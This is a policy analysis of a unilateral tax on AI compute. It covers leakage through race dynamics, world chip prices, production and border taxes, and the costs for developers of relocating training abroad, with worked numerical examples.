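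The evidence suggests that some developers are markedly less careful than others, but it doesn't establish a harm ratio of four, seven or any other number. A government considering a tax would do better to test a range of ratios, including two and four, since no measurements so far rule out either. At 14 per cent activity leakage, a ratio of two gives risk leakage of 28 per cent and a ratio of four gives 56 per cent, so the tax still reduces danger. At 50 per cent activity leakage, a ratio of two gives risk leakage of 100 per cent, which cancels the tax's benefit, and a ratio of four gives 200 per cent, which means the added harm abroad is twice the harm that Home avoided.

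## How foreign developers and governments respond

Leakage depends on how developers in Foreign respond when a tax slows Home's developers. If they train more than they otherwise would, the extra training offsets some of Home's reduction. If they train the same amount, there is no leakage. If they train less, activity leakage is negative and the world's training falls by more than Home's. Foreign governments can copy the tax, ignore it or try to attract the developers who pay it.

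### The race argument

The usual objection to slowing down alone is that a rival will win the race to advanced AI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that some policy analysts call rigorous safety testing an "alignment tax" that the United States cannot afford while it competes with China. Against an actual tax, the argument needs four premises:

1. Foreign developers will press on whatever Home does.
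2. The tax will slow Home's developers enough to cost them their lead.
3. Whoever takes the lead will keep it.
4. A foreign lead would be worse for Home than the danger the tax removes.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe the argument that rivals will press on because the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. They reject this picture, partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, disputes the other three premises, which he says underlie the wider case for cutting AI regulation to win the race.

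If rivals would train as fast as they can whether or not Home introduces a tax, their response would cause no leakage, because they could not speed up any further. Home would lose some of its lead, but the world's training would fall by the full amount that Home gave up, unless developers relocated or chips became cheaper abroad. The race argument is therefore mainly about who leads, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that a tax would only move training elsewhere.

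Whether losing the lead is worse than the danger depends on how much a short lead is worth. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable. Abiri argues that racing without safeguards only gives adversaries the same dangerous capabilities a few months later. He accepts that taking that risk might be rational if a year's lead brought decisive benefits, as people who expect AI to improve itself rapidly believe.

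### How much of the lead a tax would cost

The blogger Scott Alexander (2025), in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, estimated that safety rules would add 1 to 2 per cent to the cost of training. He put a large developer's safety testing at about $25 million, or 0.1 per cent of a $25 billion training run. People at AI companies told him that delay and complexity would make the true cost about ten times higher, or 1 per cent, and he allowed another 1 per cent for future rules. The United States had about ten times as much AI compute as China, and a 2 per cent cost would reduce that to about 9.8 times.

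*Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a reply on the blog Strange Loop Canon, accepts most of Scott Alexander's points but not his conclusion. It argues that compliance slows down everyone else in an organisation. Facebook's legal department employs about 2.5 per cent of the company's staff, but in the blogger's view it holds the business back by far more than that. The blogger also expects rules to accumulate over time, and doubts Alexander's assumption that China will remain content to follow.

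Neither side has measured the delay. Alexander's figure includes an allowance for it, which the reply overlooks, but the allowance comes from informal conversations. Abiri is more optimistic than either and argues that good regulation often speeds up innovation. One of his examples is a British scheme for testing financial products under supervision, which cut firms' approval times by 40 per cent. That may be a fair defence of clear licensing rules, but not of a corrective tax, which works by making dangerous training more expensive.

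Such a tax could also cost far more than 2 per cent. The table shows how much of a compute lead American developers would keep if the tax raised the price of each unit of compute and their spending stayed the same. The starting ratios, which Alexander cites, are projections by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. They compare the compute each country would add in 2026, not the total it owns.

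| Chip policy | US compute relative to China's, no tax | Costs up 2% | Costs up 25% | Costs up 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No smuggling to China | 31 | 30.4 | 24.8 | 15.5 |
| Smuggling continues | 10 | 9.8 | 8 | 5 |
| US allows advanced chip exports | 2 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1 |

A tax that doubled costs would eliminate a twofold US advantage in compute, but would leave the United States well ahead if its advantage were tenfold. This supports Alexander's view that export policy matters much more to the race than the safety rules he considered, though it may not matter more than a large tax.

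A large lead in compute can, however, produce only a small lead in models. Alexander equated a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years, but CAISI's tests in 2026 put leading Chinese models only about six to eight months behind. Abiri cites earlier rankings based on users' preferences, in which the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025, even though the United States had roughly ten times the compute. He attributes the narrowing to more efficient training, open publication of models, security breaches and researchers changing jobs.

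### When followers copy the leader

If followers depend on copying, slowing the leader also slows them. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that advances through its own research and through diffusion, which is what it picks up from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month:

follower's speed = own research + diffusion rate × gap

Suppose a leading developer and a follower both advance by 5 points a month on some scale of capability, with the follower 40 points behind. The follower gains 1 point a month from its own research and 4 points, or 10 per cent of the gap, from diffusion. A tax then slows the leader to 4 points a month. As the gap narrows, the follower has less to copy, and the gap settles at 30 points, where the follower also advances by 4 points a month. The tax has slowed both developers by a fifth. The follower may be using as much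 compute as before, so activity leakage could be zero while the danger from its models grows more slowly.

Gan assumes that the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped completely. Both figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and together they imply that the follower initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from diffusion. A leader could then slow to about 13 per cent of full speed without the follower ever overtaking it. The 81 per cent figure is sensitive to these assumptions. In a simpler version of the model, a lead of four months implies 94 per cent and eight months 58 per cent. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it would catch a stopped leader in 4.4 months instead of 12.

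In Gan's simulations, a 12-month pause by the leader alone, with safety research continuing, reduces the probability of a global catastrophe from 80 to 29 per cent. A pause by both countries reduces it to 27 per cent. These results assume that the first country to reach the most advanced AI also ends the danger from the other's programme. Without that assumption, the probability after a two-year pause by both countries is 79 per cent instead of 7 per cent.

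Some limits on the leader make the world less safe in the same simulations. A ceiling on the leader's monthly risk lowers the danger from its own models, but it slows the leader mostly at the end, when models are most capable and the follower can catch up. Gan doesn't simulate a tax, but a tax on expected harm might have the same problem if its rate rose steeply as models became more dangerous. A flat compute tax would spread the delay more evenly.

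Safety methods can also spread. In Gan's model, a year of the leader's safety research reduces the danger of its later models to about 36 per cent of what it would have been. The follower learns half as fast, so its danger falls only to about 60 per cent. If it adopted everything the leader learned, its danger would also fall to 36 per cent, and the reduction would apply to all its training, not just the part that leaked. But the follower would have to want the methods, and a copied precaution may not give it a better product to sell, as a copied capability does. Alexander suggests that American caution could strengthen the people in China who favour safety, which is plausible but hard to test.

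### Whether a closer rival races harder

Slowing the leader brings its rival closer, which could make both more reckless or give them a reason to slow down together. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study this in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, using a model of two firms that can each develop AI at any speed up to a maximum. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate below that maximum. When the more capable firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible.

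Whether firms race or slow down together depends on the level of risk. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, β the rate at which it shrinks with its rival's, and g the speed of safety progress as a share of the maximum development speed. Firms whose capability starts level with safety knowledge cannot sustain a joint slowdown if the risk is below (1 − g)(α − β). Above (1 − g)α, permanent racing is not an equilibrium, because a firm would gain by slowing down even if its rival always raced. Between the two values, both racing and joint restraint are equilibria, and what each firm does depends on what it expects from the other.

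With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two values are 0.5 and 1. In Fudenberg and Koh's example with a risk of 0.9, a leader that slows down until its rival catches up does well if both then hold back. If the rival keeps racing, the leader earns about 1.5 per cent less than it would have by racing from the start. In either case the rival goes at full speed until it catches up, so observers could not tell from its behaviour just after a tax whether it intended to slow down later.

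In the model, a tax would reduce what Home's developers gain by pulling ahead. Foreign's developers don't pay the tax, so it can change their behaviour only by changing what they expect Home's developers to do. Those expectations depend on what Foreign's developers can observe. Joint restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal models for a time, because a firm that abandons restraint can build a larger lead before its rival finds out. Public tax records might help a little, although they would show how much compute a developer used, not what its models could do.

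*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. In this model, taking resources away from each firm always delays artificial general intelligence, but can raise or lower the chance that its arrival is disastrous, depending on the size of the market. Dividing the same resources among more firms increases the danger, because more of the total goes into speed. A tax that weakened a dominant developer and let several others catch up could therefore do harm even if total compute stayed the same.

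There is one recent case of developers responding to a call for restraint. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed slowing frontier development so that safety research could catch up, and Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. But all four lead American companies, and publicly supporting a slowdown is a much smaller sacrifice than carrying one out.

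### An experiment on falling behind

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Fernández Domingos and Han had people play a simple race. They recruited 471 participants online and analysed the choices of 338, in 172 pairs. Each participant played a company competing with one other. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. The game lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won a prize worth £2. Unsafe choices raised the chance that a winner would lose everything, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

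Participants chose Unsafe about 58 per cent of the time. Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. Neither prediction held. The findings about competition need confirmation because they come from exploratory analyses run afterwards.

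The clearest finding is that players copied each other. Among players who had just chosen Safe and were roughly level, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two main analyses. When a player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, players who were further ahead were instead more likely to choose Unsafe again.

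Taken at face value, this result is mildly encouraging for a unilateral tax. If the tax narrowed the gap, the follower would have less catching up to do, and a more careful leader might make its rival more careful. But the experiment did not randomly assign which players fell behind, so something else may explain their choices.

The experiment also can't show how states would behave. Only the player who took a risk could suffer from it, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm both sides. Players could see each other's past choices, progress and accumulated risk, but a government may not know what its rivals are developing. The players also couldn't negotiate or agree to slow down, and they risked a few pounds over about 20 minutes. Governments make such decisions over years, through officials and legislatures that often disagree, and with national security at stake. The payoffs also favoured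 recklessness, since two players who both chose Unsafe earned twice as much per round as two who both chose Safe.

### How governments compete over rules

In *AI regulation*, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025) describe regulation as a game in three steps. First, a government regulates what happens on its territory. Companies then comply, withdraw from the market, or move the regulated activity abroad while still serving customers in the original country. Google, for instance, scanned books in the United States, where copyright law was more permissive, and offered its book search to Europeans. In the third step, the government either tolerates the companies' response or extends its rules to activity abroad.

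Other governments may encourage such moves. Lancieri and colleagues give the example of Ireland, which attracted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation, and prompted Luxembourg and the Netherlands to match its incentives. A country that attracted AI training this way would gain jobs and revenue but share the risk with the rest of the world.

Lancieri and colleagues expect one of four outcomes. The last column of the table applies them to an AI risk tax.

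| Outcome | Their example | What it could mean for Home's tax |
|---|---|---|
| Different local regimes coexist | Consumer protection | Home taxes, others don't, and Home tolerates some avoidance |
| Countries harmonise their rules | Competition law | Other countries adopt similar taxes |
| One power's rules spread | Apple's worldwide switch to the charging socket that the EU required | Foreign developers adopt precautions that lower their tax in Home |
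| Rules fragment | Online content | Some developers leave Home's market |

A tax is less likely than a product standard to spread from one power to the rest of the world. Apple changed its phones everywhere to meet one power's standard because making one version was cheaper than making two, but companies don't pay a tax where they don't owe it. The precautions a tax encourages could spread, because a developer trains a model once and sells it in many countries, but only if the tax applied to foreign developers and charged them less when they were more careful.

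Lancieri and colleagues predict that AI regulation will be fragmented, with occasional bursts of cooperation, because governments think leadership in AI is too important to let another country set the rules. They also see a risk that companies will play governments off against each other until safeguards weaken everywhere. In a summary for the website ProMarket, they interpret the January 2025 US executive order, which withdrew several safety measures, as a possible invitation for companies to move their operations to America. A European tax on AI risk would give companies another reason to move there.

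Abiri uses the phrase "mutually assured deregulation" for the same danger between rival powers, where each removes safeguards for fear of the other and both end up less safe. China's record partly supports this account. In 2023 its government dropped a general licensing requirement from its draft rules on generative AI, a change Abiri links to competition with the United States. But it kept mandatory security assessments, and Baidu had to hold back its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months while regulators completed one. That delay weakens the claim that China would never restrain its own developers during a race, though it also shows that safety rules can slow a company more than Alexander's figure of 1 or 2 per cent of costs suggests.

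## How a compute tax changes the world price of chips

A compute tax in Home can increase training abroad even if no developer moves and no foreign government changes its policy. If Home's developers buy fewer chips because of the tax, chipmakers may cut their prices to sell the remaining chips, and developers in Foreign then buy more. This is the chip-price channel, which resembles carbon leakage through fuel prices.

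### Calculating the leakage

For a small tax, the leakage depends on three quantities:

- s is Foreign's share of the world's chip purchases.
- e is Foreign's demand elasticity, the percentage by which its purchases rise when the price falls by 1 per cent.
- k is the supply elasticity, the percentage by which chip production falls when the price falls by 1 per cent.

Suppose chipmakers sell 7,200 chips a month in Home and 2,800 in Foreign, and Home's tax reduces demand until the price they receive has fallen by 1 per cent. If e is 1, Foreign buys 28 more chips. If k is 0.5, chipmakers produce 50 fewer. Home must therefore be buying 78 fewer, of which 28 now go abroad, so leakage is 28/78, or 36 per cent. In general, a 1 per cent fall in price raises Foreign's purchases by e × s per cent of world output and lowers production by k per cent. Home's reduction is the sum of the two, which gives:

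L = e s / (k + e s)

Home's own demand elasticity determines how far a given tax lowers the price, but it cancels out of the leakage rate. The table uses a foreign share of 28 per cent, roughly the share of AI compute that has gone to countries other than the United States since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The elasticities are illustrative.

| Supply elasticity (k) | Leakage if e = 0.5 | Leakage if e = 1 | Leakage if e = 2 |
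|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 22% | 36% | 53% |
| 2 | 7% | 12% | 22% |

If production is fixed, every chip that Home stops buying goes abroad, even if Foreign's buyers respond only weakly to price. Leakage falls quickly once chipmakers cut production.

### How fixed the supply is

In 2026 the market was close to the top row of the table. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a report from the Institute for Progress, concluded that exporting newly made Nvidia H200 chips to China would leave fewer chips for American customers, because of "near-total supply inelasticity in 2026". An AI chip needs a logic die to do the calculations, high-bandwidth memory to feed it data, and advanced packaging to join them, and a shortage of any one limits production. Taiwan's TSMC makes the logic dies for nearly all leading AI chips. Demand for its 3-nanometre wafers, the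 silicon discs cut into dies, was about three times its capacity, and some customers reportedly offered double the usual price. All three big memory makers had sold their entire 2026 output, and one of them, Micron, expected to meet only half to two-thirds of demand.

Nvidia showed in early March 2026 how quickly chip production can shift from one country's customers to another's. While waiting for China to approve imports of the H200, it stopped making the chip and switched the capacity to its newer Vera Rubin chips. OpenAI, Google and other American firms had already ordered those chips, according to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026). Nvidia restarted H200 production later that month. A tax that reduced American orders could free capacity for foreign customers in the same way.

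The formula assumes that the price balances supply and demand, which it did only partly in 2026. When customers are queuing, any chips that one buyer gives up go to the next in line, who may also be in Home. With demand at three times capacity, a small American tax might only move chips from one American company to another, leaving both the price and Foreign's purchases unchanged.

The shortage also shows only that chipmakers could not produce more. A tax reduces demand, so its effect depends on whether they would produce less. CNAS, an American think tank, describes how AI companies obtained more wafers by outbidding smartphone makers. If AI demand fell far enough, some of that capacity could go back to phones, and production of AI chips would fall even though the factories stayed full. Logic dies have the most alternative buyers. In 2025 the four largest AI chip designers used over 90 per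 cent of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced logic, according to Epoch AI. Still, AI companies were bidding so much more than smartphone makers that a small tax would probably not have moved capacity back to phones.

A tax on training alone would leak less than a tax on all computing, because Home's other uses would absorb some of the freed chips. IFP cites a forecast that running finished models, called inference, would take up to two-thirds of all compute in 2026. If inference takes two-thirds in both Home and Foreign, Home's inference accounts for 48 per cent of the world's compute, Foreign's inference for about 19 per cent and Foreign's training for about 9 per cent. If supply is also fixed and all untaxed uses respond equally to price, Foreign's training would absorb only 12 per cent of the compute that Home's training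 gave up. The figure would be higher if developers disguised training as inference to avoid the tax, since Home's real reduction in training would then be smaller.

### Supply over several years

Supply is less rigid over longer periods. Epoch AI finds that the computing power added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. This growth does not measure k, because it reflects rising demand and better chip designs as well as new factories. TSMC's manufacturing capacity has historically grown much more slowly. 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]* reports the company's own figure, a mid to high single-digit percentage a year.

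Chipmakers respond to demand, but with a delay. CNAS estimates that a factory takes two to four years to build. In October 2026 TSMC raised its forecast for that year's sales growth to 44 per cent but left its investment budget unchanged (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026). On the same day it announced an extra 3-nanometre factory because of strong demand, with production due to start in the first half of 2028 (张, *台积电法说会*, 2026). Supply may therefore be almost fixed for a year or two and considerably more elastic after that.

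How elastic the supply of chips becomes depends on what a few cautious companies expect. Earlier booms had left TSMC and the main memory makers with factories they did not need, so they invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even though spending on AI was surging. They could build less in response to a tax they expected to last, but they might ignore one they expected the next government to repeal.

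Because the industry is growing, leakage in a tax's later years matters more than leakage at the start. If sales of computing power kept doubling every nine months, the chips sold in the tax's first two years would provide only about 14 per cent of the compute sold in its first four. High early leakage would affect a small part of the total.

### When governments cap foreign sales

With fixed supply, leakage is 100 per cent only if Foreign's buyers can purchase as many chips as they want. Suppose instead that chipmakers produce 100 chips, governments allow exports of only 28, and foreign buyers already purchase all 28. Each chip sells for $30,000, and Home introduces a $6,000 tax on using one. Home's buyers will not purchase all 72 remaining chips at $36,000 each, including the tax, and the chipmakers cannot sell them anywhere else. The price in Home therefore falls to $24,000, buyers still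 pay $30,000 including the tax, and all 72 chips operate in Home as before.

In this case the tax causes no leakage, but it does not reduce training either. It moves $432,000 from chipmakers to the treasury. Chipmakers could lose a good deal of revenue before idling a factory made sense. 张 reports that TSMC's gross margin, the share of sales left after production costs, was 66 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. The tax would reduce danger only later, if lower profits led chipmakers to build fewer factories.

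In practice, caps cover only some countries. In January 2026 the US government began to allow case-by-case exports of the H200 to China, up to half the volume shipped to American customers, but most other countries face no such limit. Epoch AI puts China's share of AI compute at about 10 per cent, which leaves other foreign countries with about 18 per cent. If those other countries alone could buy more, and e were 1, leakage would be 26 per cent at a supply elasticity of 0.5 and 8 per cent at 2. With fixed supply it would still be 100 per cent, because they would buy all the chips that Home gave up. Smuggling would weaken the cap on China.

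An American tax would also lower the cap on Nvidia's chip exports to China, because the cap is half the volume sold in the United States and the tax would reduce those sales. But exporters must certify that their sales will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from American customers, which would be easier to show if those customers wanted fewer chips.

Restrictions on the type of chip China can buy also affect leakage. IFP calculates that the memory in 100,000 H200s could have gone into 75,000 of Nvidia's more powerful B200s, so the United States loses 1.7 times as much computing power as China gains from each H200 exported. If a tax led American developers to buy fewer B200s, memory were the scarce input, and China could buy only H200s, each unit of compute the developers gave up would free enough memory to give China about 0.59 units. Leakage would therefore be at most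 59 per cent, even if China received all the freed memory.

### Taxing supply as well as demand

A tax on chip production makes chips more expensive to supply, so it raises their world price, whereas a tax on computing lowers it. Customers in every country buy fewer chips at the higher price. The leakage is also of a different kind, because chipmakers outside Home do not pay the tax and can sell more at that price.

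Kortum and Weisbach (2025) show in *Optimal Unilateral Carbon Policy* that the best policy for countries acting alone combines the two kinds of tax. In their model, Home taxes fossil fuel extraction at a rate equal to the full worldwide harm from the carbon. It adds a border adjustment at a lower rate, with a charge on imported fuel and on the carbon emitted in making imported goods, and a refund on exported fuel. Exported goods get no refund, but Home subsidises some low-carbon exports to displace dirtier foreign products.

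The lower border rate divides the tax between supply and demand. *Climate Change Policy in the International Context*, an earlier article by Weisbach and Kortum, gives the example of a $100 tax on extraction with a $60 border adjustment. This leaves $40 on extraction and shifts $60 to the use of fuel in Home. The tax on extraction raises the world price and the tax on use lowers it, so foreign producers and foreign users both have less reason to expand than they would under a single large tax.

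Home could charge makers $5,000 per chip, refund $3,000 on each chip they export and charge $3,000 on each import. Exported chips would still carry $2,000 of tax. Refunding the full $5,000 would turn the policy into a tax on computing in Home, which would then have its full effect on foreign computing through the world price of chips.

In simulations where each tonne of carbon dioxide does $400 of harm and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopts the best policy, world emissions fall by a fifth and welfare rises by nearly $1.5 trillion. The group produces only about a third of world emissions. Weisbach and Kortum's earlier article simulates policies that each cost 4 per cent of consumption. A conventional carbon tax lowers world emissions by about 7 per cent, the same tax with border adjustments by 9.5 per cent, and a combined tax on extraction and production by 15 per cent. The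 combined tax needs border adjustments only on fuel, which is easy to measure. A chip version would be similarly practical, because chips are easy to count at the border.

Weisbach and Kortum give a simple rule for dividing the tax:

supply tax × foreign supply elasticity × foreign production = demand tax × foreign demand elasticity × foreign consumption

The two taxes add up to the full harm. If foreign producers cannot expand at all, Home should put the whole tax on supply, and by acting alone it achieves the same result as the best worldwide policy. If foreign supply responds strongly to price, a supply tax works badly because foreign producers replace much of what Home stops producing.

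### Chipmakers that the tax would miss

A production tax works only if the taxing countries have authority over most chip production. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, which design most of the world's AI chips, are based in the United States, and the factories that make the chips are in Taiwan. The United States could therefore tax most of the supply through the designers' worldwide sales, and Taiwan could do so through the factories' output. The European Union would find this harder because it designs and makes few AI chips. Its position is similar in Kortum and Weisbach's simulations, where the EU acting alone hardly reduces world emissions because it extracts very little fossil fuel. However, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, so a tax on those machines might be an alternative.

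Huawei, a Chinese company, would be the main untaxed chipmaker. It accounted for about 6 per cent of AI chips in 2025 and relies on a separate manufacturing chain because of American export controls, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). The table applies Weisbach and Kortum's rule to that share and to a hypothetical 20 per cent, again assuming that Foreign buys 28 per cent of chips and has a demand elasticity of 1. The last column shows how much of the fall in taxed production the untaxed makers would replace if the whole tax were on production and world demand also had an elasticity of 1.

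| Untaxed makers' share | Their supply elasticity | Share of the tax to put on production | Taxed production replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.5 | 90% | 3% |
| 6% | 2 | 70% | 11% |
| 20% | 0.5 | 74% | 9% |
| 20% | 2 | 41% | 29% |

At Huawei's present size, most of the tax belongs on production, even if Huawei responds strongly to price. For now, it probably could not respond strongly. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie 2026) reports that the company admitted in September 2026 that its supply could not keep up with demand. IFP estimates that one million H200s would give Chinese AI companies about four times as much computing power as all the AI chips China could make in 2026.

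That could change within a few years. Huawei has brought forward the training version of its next chip by three quarters and is exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). A tax that raised the price of Nvidia's chips would help Huawei most in countries where customers can choose between the two. In China, export controls and the government's drive for self-sufficiency already give Huawei strong reasons to expand, so a tax might add little.

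The carbon result does not fully carry over to chips. A power station burns its fuel once, but a chip works for years, and a production tax would not reach chips that customers already own. Epoch AI found that developers typically use a leading chip for frontier models until about four years after its release. Kortum and Weisbach also require that the policy leave Foreign no worse off, if necessary through payments from Home. A chip tax without such payments would raise costs for foreign users and give their governments another reason to support untaxed chipmakers.

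While chip factories are running at capacity, a production tax would mostly reduce profits, just as a tax on computing does when foreign sales are capped. Chipmakers would keep producing as long as each chip remained profitable, so AI training worldwide would hardly fall. But the tax would not give them a reason to redirect chips from Home to Foreign, which is an advantage over a tax on computing when some foreign buyers face no cap.

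### How chip prices affect safety

Developers also use compute to make their systems safer, so a change in its price can affect the danger per unit of training. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance relative to rivals raises a developer's chance of winning a prize, while spending on safety lowers the chance of a disaster that harms them all. A government or a large compute seller can influence these choices by changing the prices developers pay.

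The effect of a higher price depends on three numbers. Let α be the rate at which safety improves with the compute spent on it, β the corresponding rate for performance, and θ the rate at which safety becomes harder to achieve as performance rises. When developers are identical, a higher price makes disaster less likely only if:

θ > α/β

Suppose that α and β are both 0.5, so the threshold for θ is 1, and that a higher price leads a developer to halve the compute it uses for both safety and performance. If θ is 1.5, the odds that it avoids causing a disaster rise by 19 per cent, because the weaker system is much easier to make safe. If θ is 0.5, the odds fall by 16 per cent, because the loss of safety work outweighs the benefit of a weaker system. Jensen and colleagues do not estimate θ for real AI systems, so we cannot tell from their model which case applies.

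In the model, a very large discount for one developer makes disaster unlikely, because its rivals can hardly compete and it can afford to spend heavily on safety. A small discount can make disaster more likely, unless θ is low. A tax on computing in Home would raise the price for Home's developers and slightly lower it for Foreign's, which resembles a small discount for Foreign. If θ were above the threshold, cheaper chips could make Foreign's training more dangerous as well as increasing it, while higher costs pushed Home's developers towards safety. A production tax would instead raise the price for both.

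Giving the more careful developer cheaper compute is not always safer either. In the model, a developer is more careful if it believes that safety is harder to achieve. When only the winner can cause a disaster and one developer is much more careful than its rival, it is safer to give a discount to the careful one. When the difference is modest, the discount can increase the risk because the rival cuts corners to keep up. The discounts in the model come with no conditions, so this result does not rule out a lower tax rate for developers who take precautions. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying discounts that developers would receive only if they committed to a level of safety.

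These results come from solving the model numerically for many combinations of parameter values, so they are not proven in general. The model also leaves out developers entering or quitting the race, which could matter a great deal when a tax is large or chips become much cheaper abroad.

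## What limits the relocation of AI training

A developer that wants to escape Home's tax needs cheap chips abroad, legal access to them, people who can run them and a data centre with enough power. It could rent computing abroad, build a data centre there, move its staff or move the whole company. The times in the table for renting, moving staff and moving the company are rough judgements, because nobody seems to have published estimates.

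| Move | Time | Cost | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent computing abroad | Weeks or months, if capacity is free | $1.2 billion for 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in one deal | Scarce chips, long contracts, security |
| Build a data centre abroad | Just over 1 year to 3.6 years | About $44 billion per gigawatt of server power | Power, permits, chip licences |
| Move staff | Months | No published estimate | Visas, employees who refuse to go |
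| Move the company | Months to years | No published estimate | Investors, exit taxes, export rules that favour American firms |

### Renting, building and moving people

The quickest way for a developer to move training abroad is to rent computing there, and the leading developers already rent at home. OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their computing from cloud providers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. The largest providers operate in many countries, so a developer might only have to ask its existing provider for capacity in another country.

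Chinese companies have shown that training in a rented foreign data centre works. Tan (2026) reports in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. In December 2025, Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider (see table).

However, there is little foreign capacity to rent. According to figures in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, countries other than the United States and China have only about 18 per cent of the world's AI compute, so replacing a tenth of American compute would take up 40 per cent of theirs. Chinese customers have already reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia, on contracts that Tan says last five to seven years. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud* reports that tenants share the capacity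 and depend on the operator's timetable. Sharing a data centre with other tenants also makes it harder to protect a valuable model from theft.

A developer that wanted to move a large share of its training would therefore have to build data centres or pay someone else to build them. The construction times in the table come from GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026), which uses Epoch AI's tracking of the largest American sites. Building OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, takes about two years, $32 billion and a few thousand construction workers, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. A country with little experience of such projects might take longer.

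Power is probably the hardest thing to find. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that the power needs of the leading clusters had doubled every year. The largest in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, needed about 300 megawatts. If the trend continued, the largest in 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, the output of nine nuclear reactors and more than any existing industrial site uses. Few countries could supply that to a newcomer. But companies may spread a training run over several sites, as Pilz and colleagues expect, and then no single country would have to provide all the power.

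A shortage of power can also push developers out of Home. In the United States, data centres are stuck in queues for a grid connection, according to the Institute for Progress' *Speed for Security Bargain for AI Data Centers*. Developers could build faster in a country with spare power.

Staff don't have to move with the chips, because engineers in California can run a cluster in Malaysia over a network. A tax on training in Home therefore gives them little reason to leave. Moving the company makes sense mainly under a residence-based tax, which applies wherever the developer trains.

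### When moving pays

A developer saves money by moving if:

tax saved > extra cost abroad + cost of delay

A constructed example gives a sense of the amounts. A developer wants to use a cluster with one gigawatt of server power for four years. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the typical cost at $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for the building, electrical equipment, land and labour. The example assumes that:

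- the hardware loses its value evenly over four years, or $7.5 billion a year, so each idle month costs $625 million;
- electricity and wages cost the same in both countries;
- Home's tax lasts all four years and Foreign never introduces one.

Suppose the developer pays an extra 5 per cent of the hardware cost and loses one month if it rents in Foreign. Suppose also that building a new data centre in Foreign instead of Home raises the non-hardware costs by 10 per cent and takes six months longer.

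A developer that already has a finished data centre in Home pays the tax for the two years it spends building a replacement. Suppose it then sells the old site for half of the $14 billion it cost, and the chips sit idle for three months during the move.

| Move | Extra cost | Cost of delay | Years of tax avoided | Break-even tax per year | As a share of yearly hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
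| Rent in Foreign | $1.5bn | $0.6bn | 4 | $0.5bn | 7% |
| Build in Foreign instead of Home | $1.4bn | $3.8bn | 4 | $1.3bn | 17% |
| Leave a finished data centre | $7bn | $1.9bn | 2 | $4.4bn | 59% |

With a tax equal to 20 per cent of hardware costs, developers would keep their finished data centres where they are but build the next ones abroad. Leakage from relocation would therefore start low and grow as developers replaced their clusters, whereas leakage through chip prices is worst at the start.

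The result for new data centres depends heavily on delay. If a site took no longer to finish in Foreign than in Home, the break-even tax would fall from 17 to 5 per cent of hardware costs. If it took six months less in Foreign, the developer would build there even without a tax. But a developer in a close race might value each month of delay at twice the cost of its idle hardware, which would raise the break-even tax to 30 per cent.

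Existing commitments can make leaving even more expensive. Faivre and Cen describe an Ohio electricity tariff that requires large data centres to pay for at least 85 per cent of their contracted capacity for up to 12 years, even if they use less.

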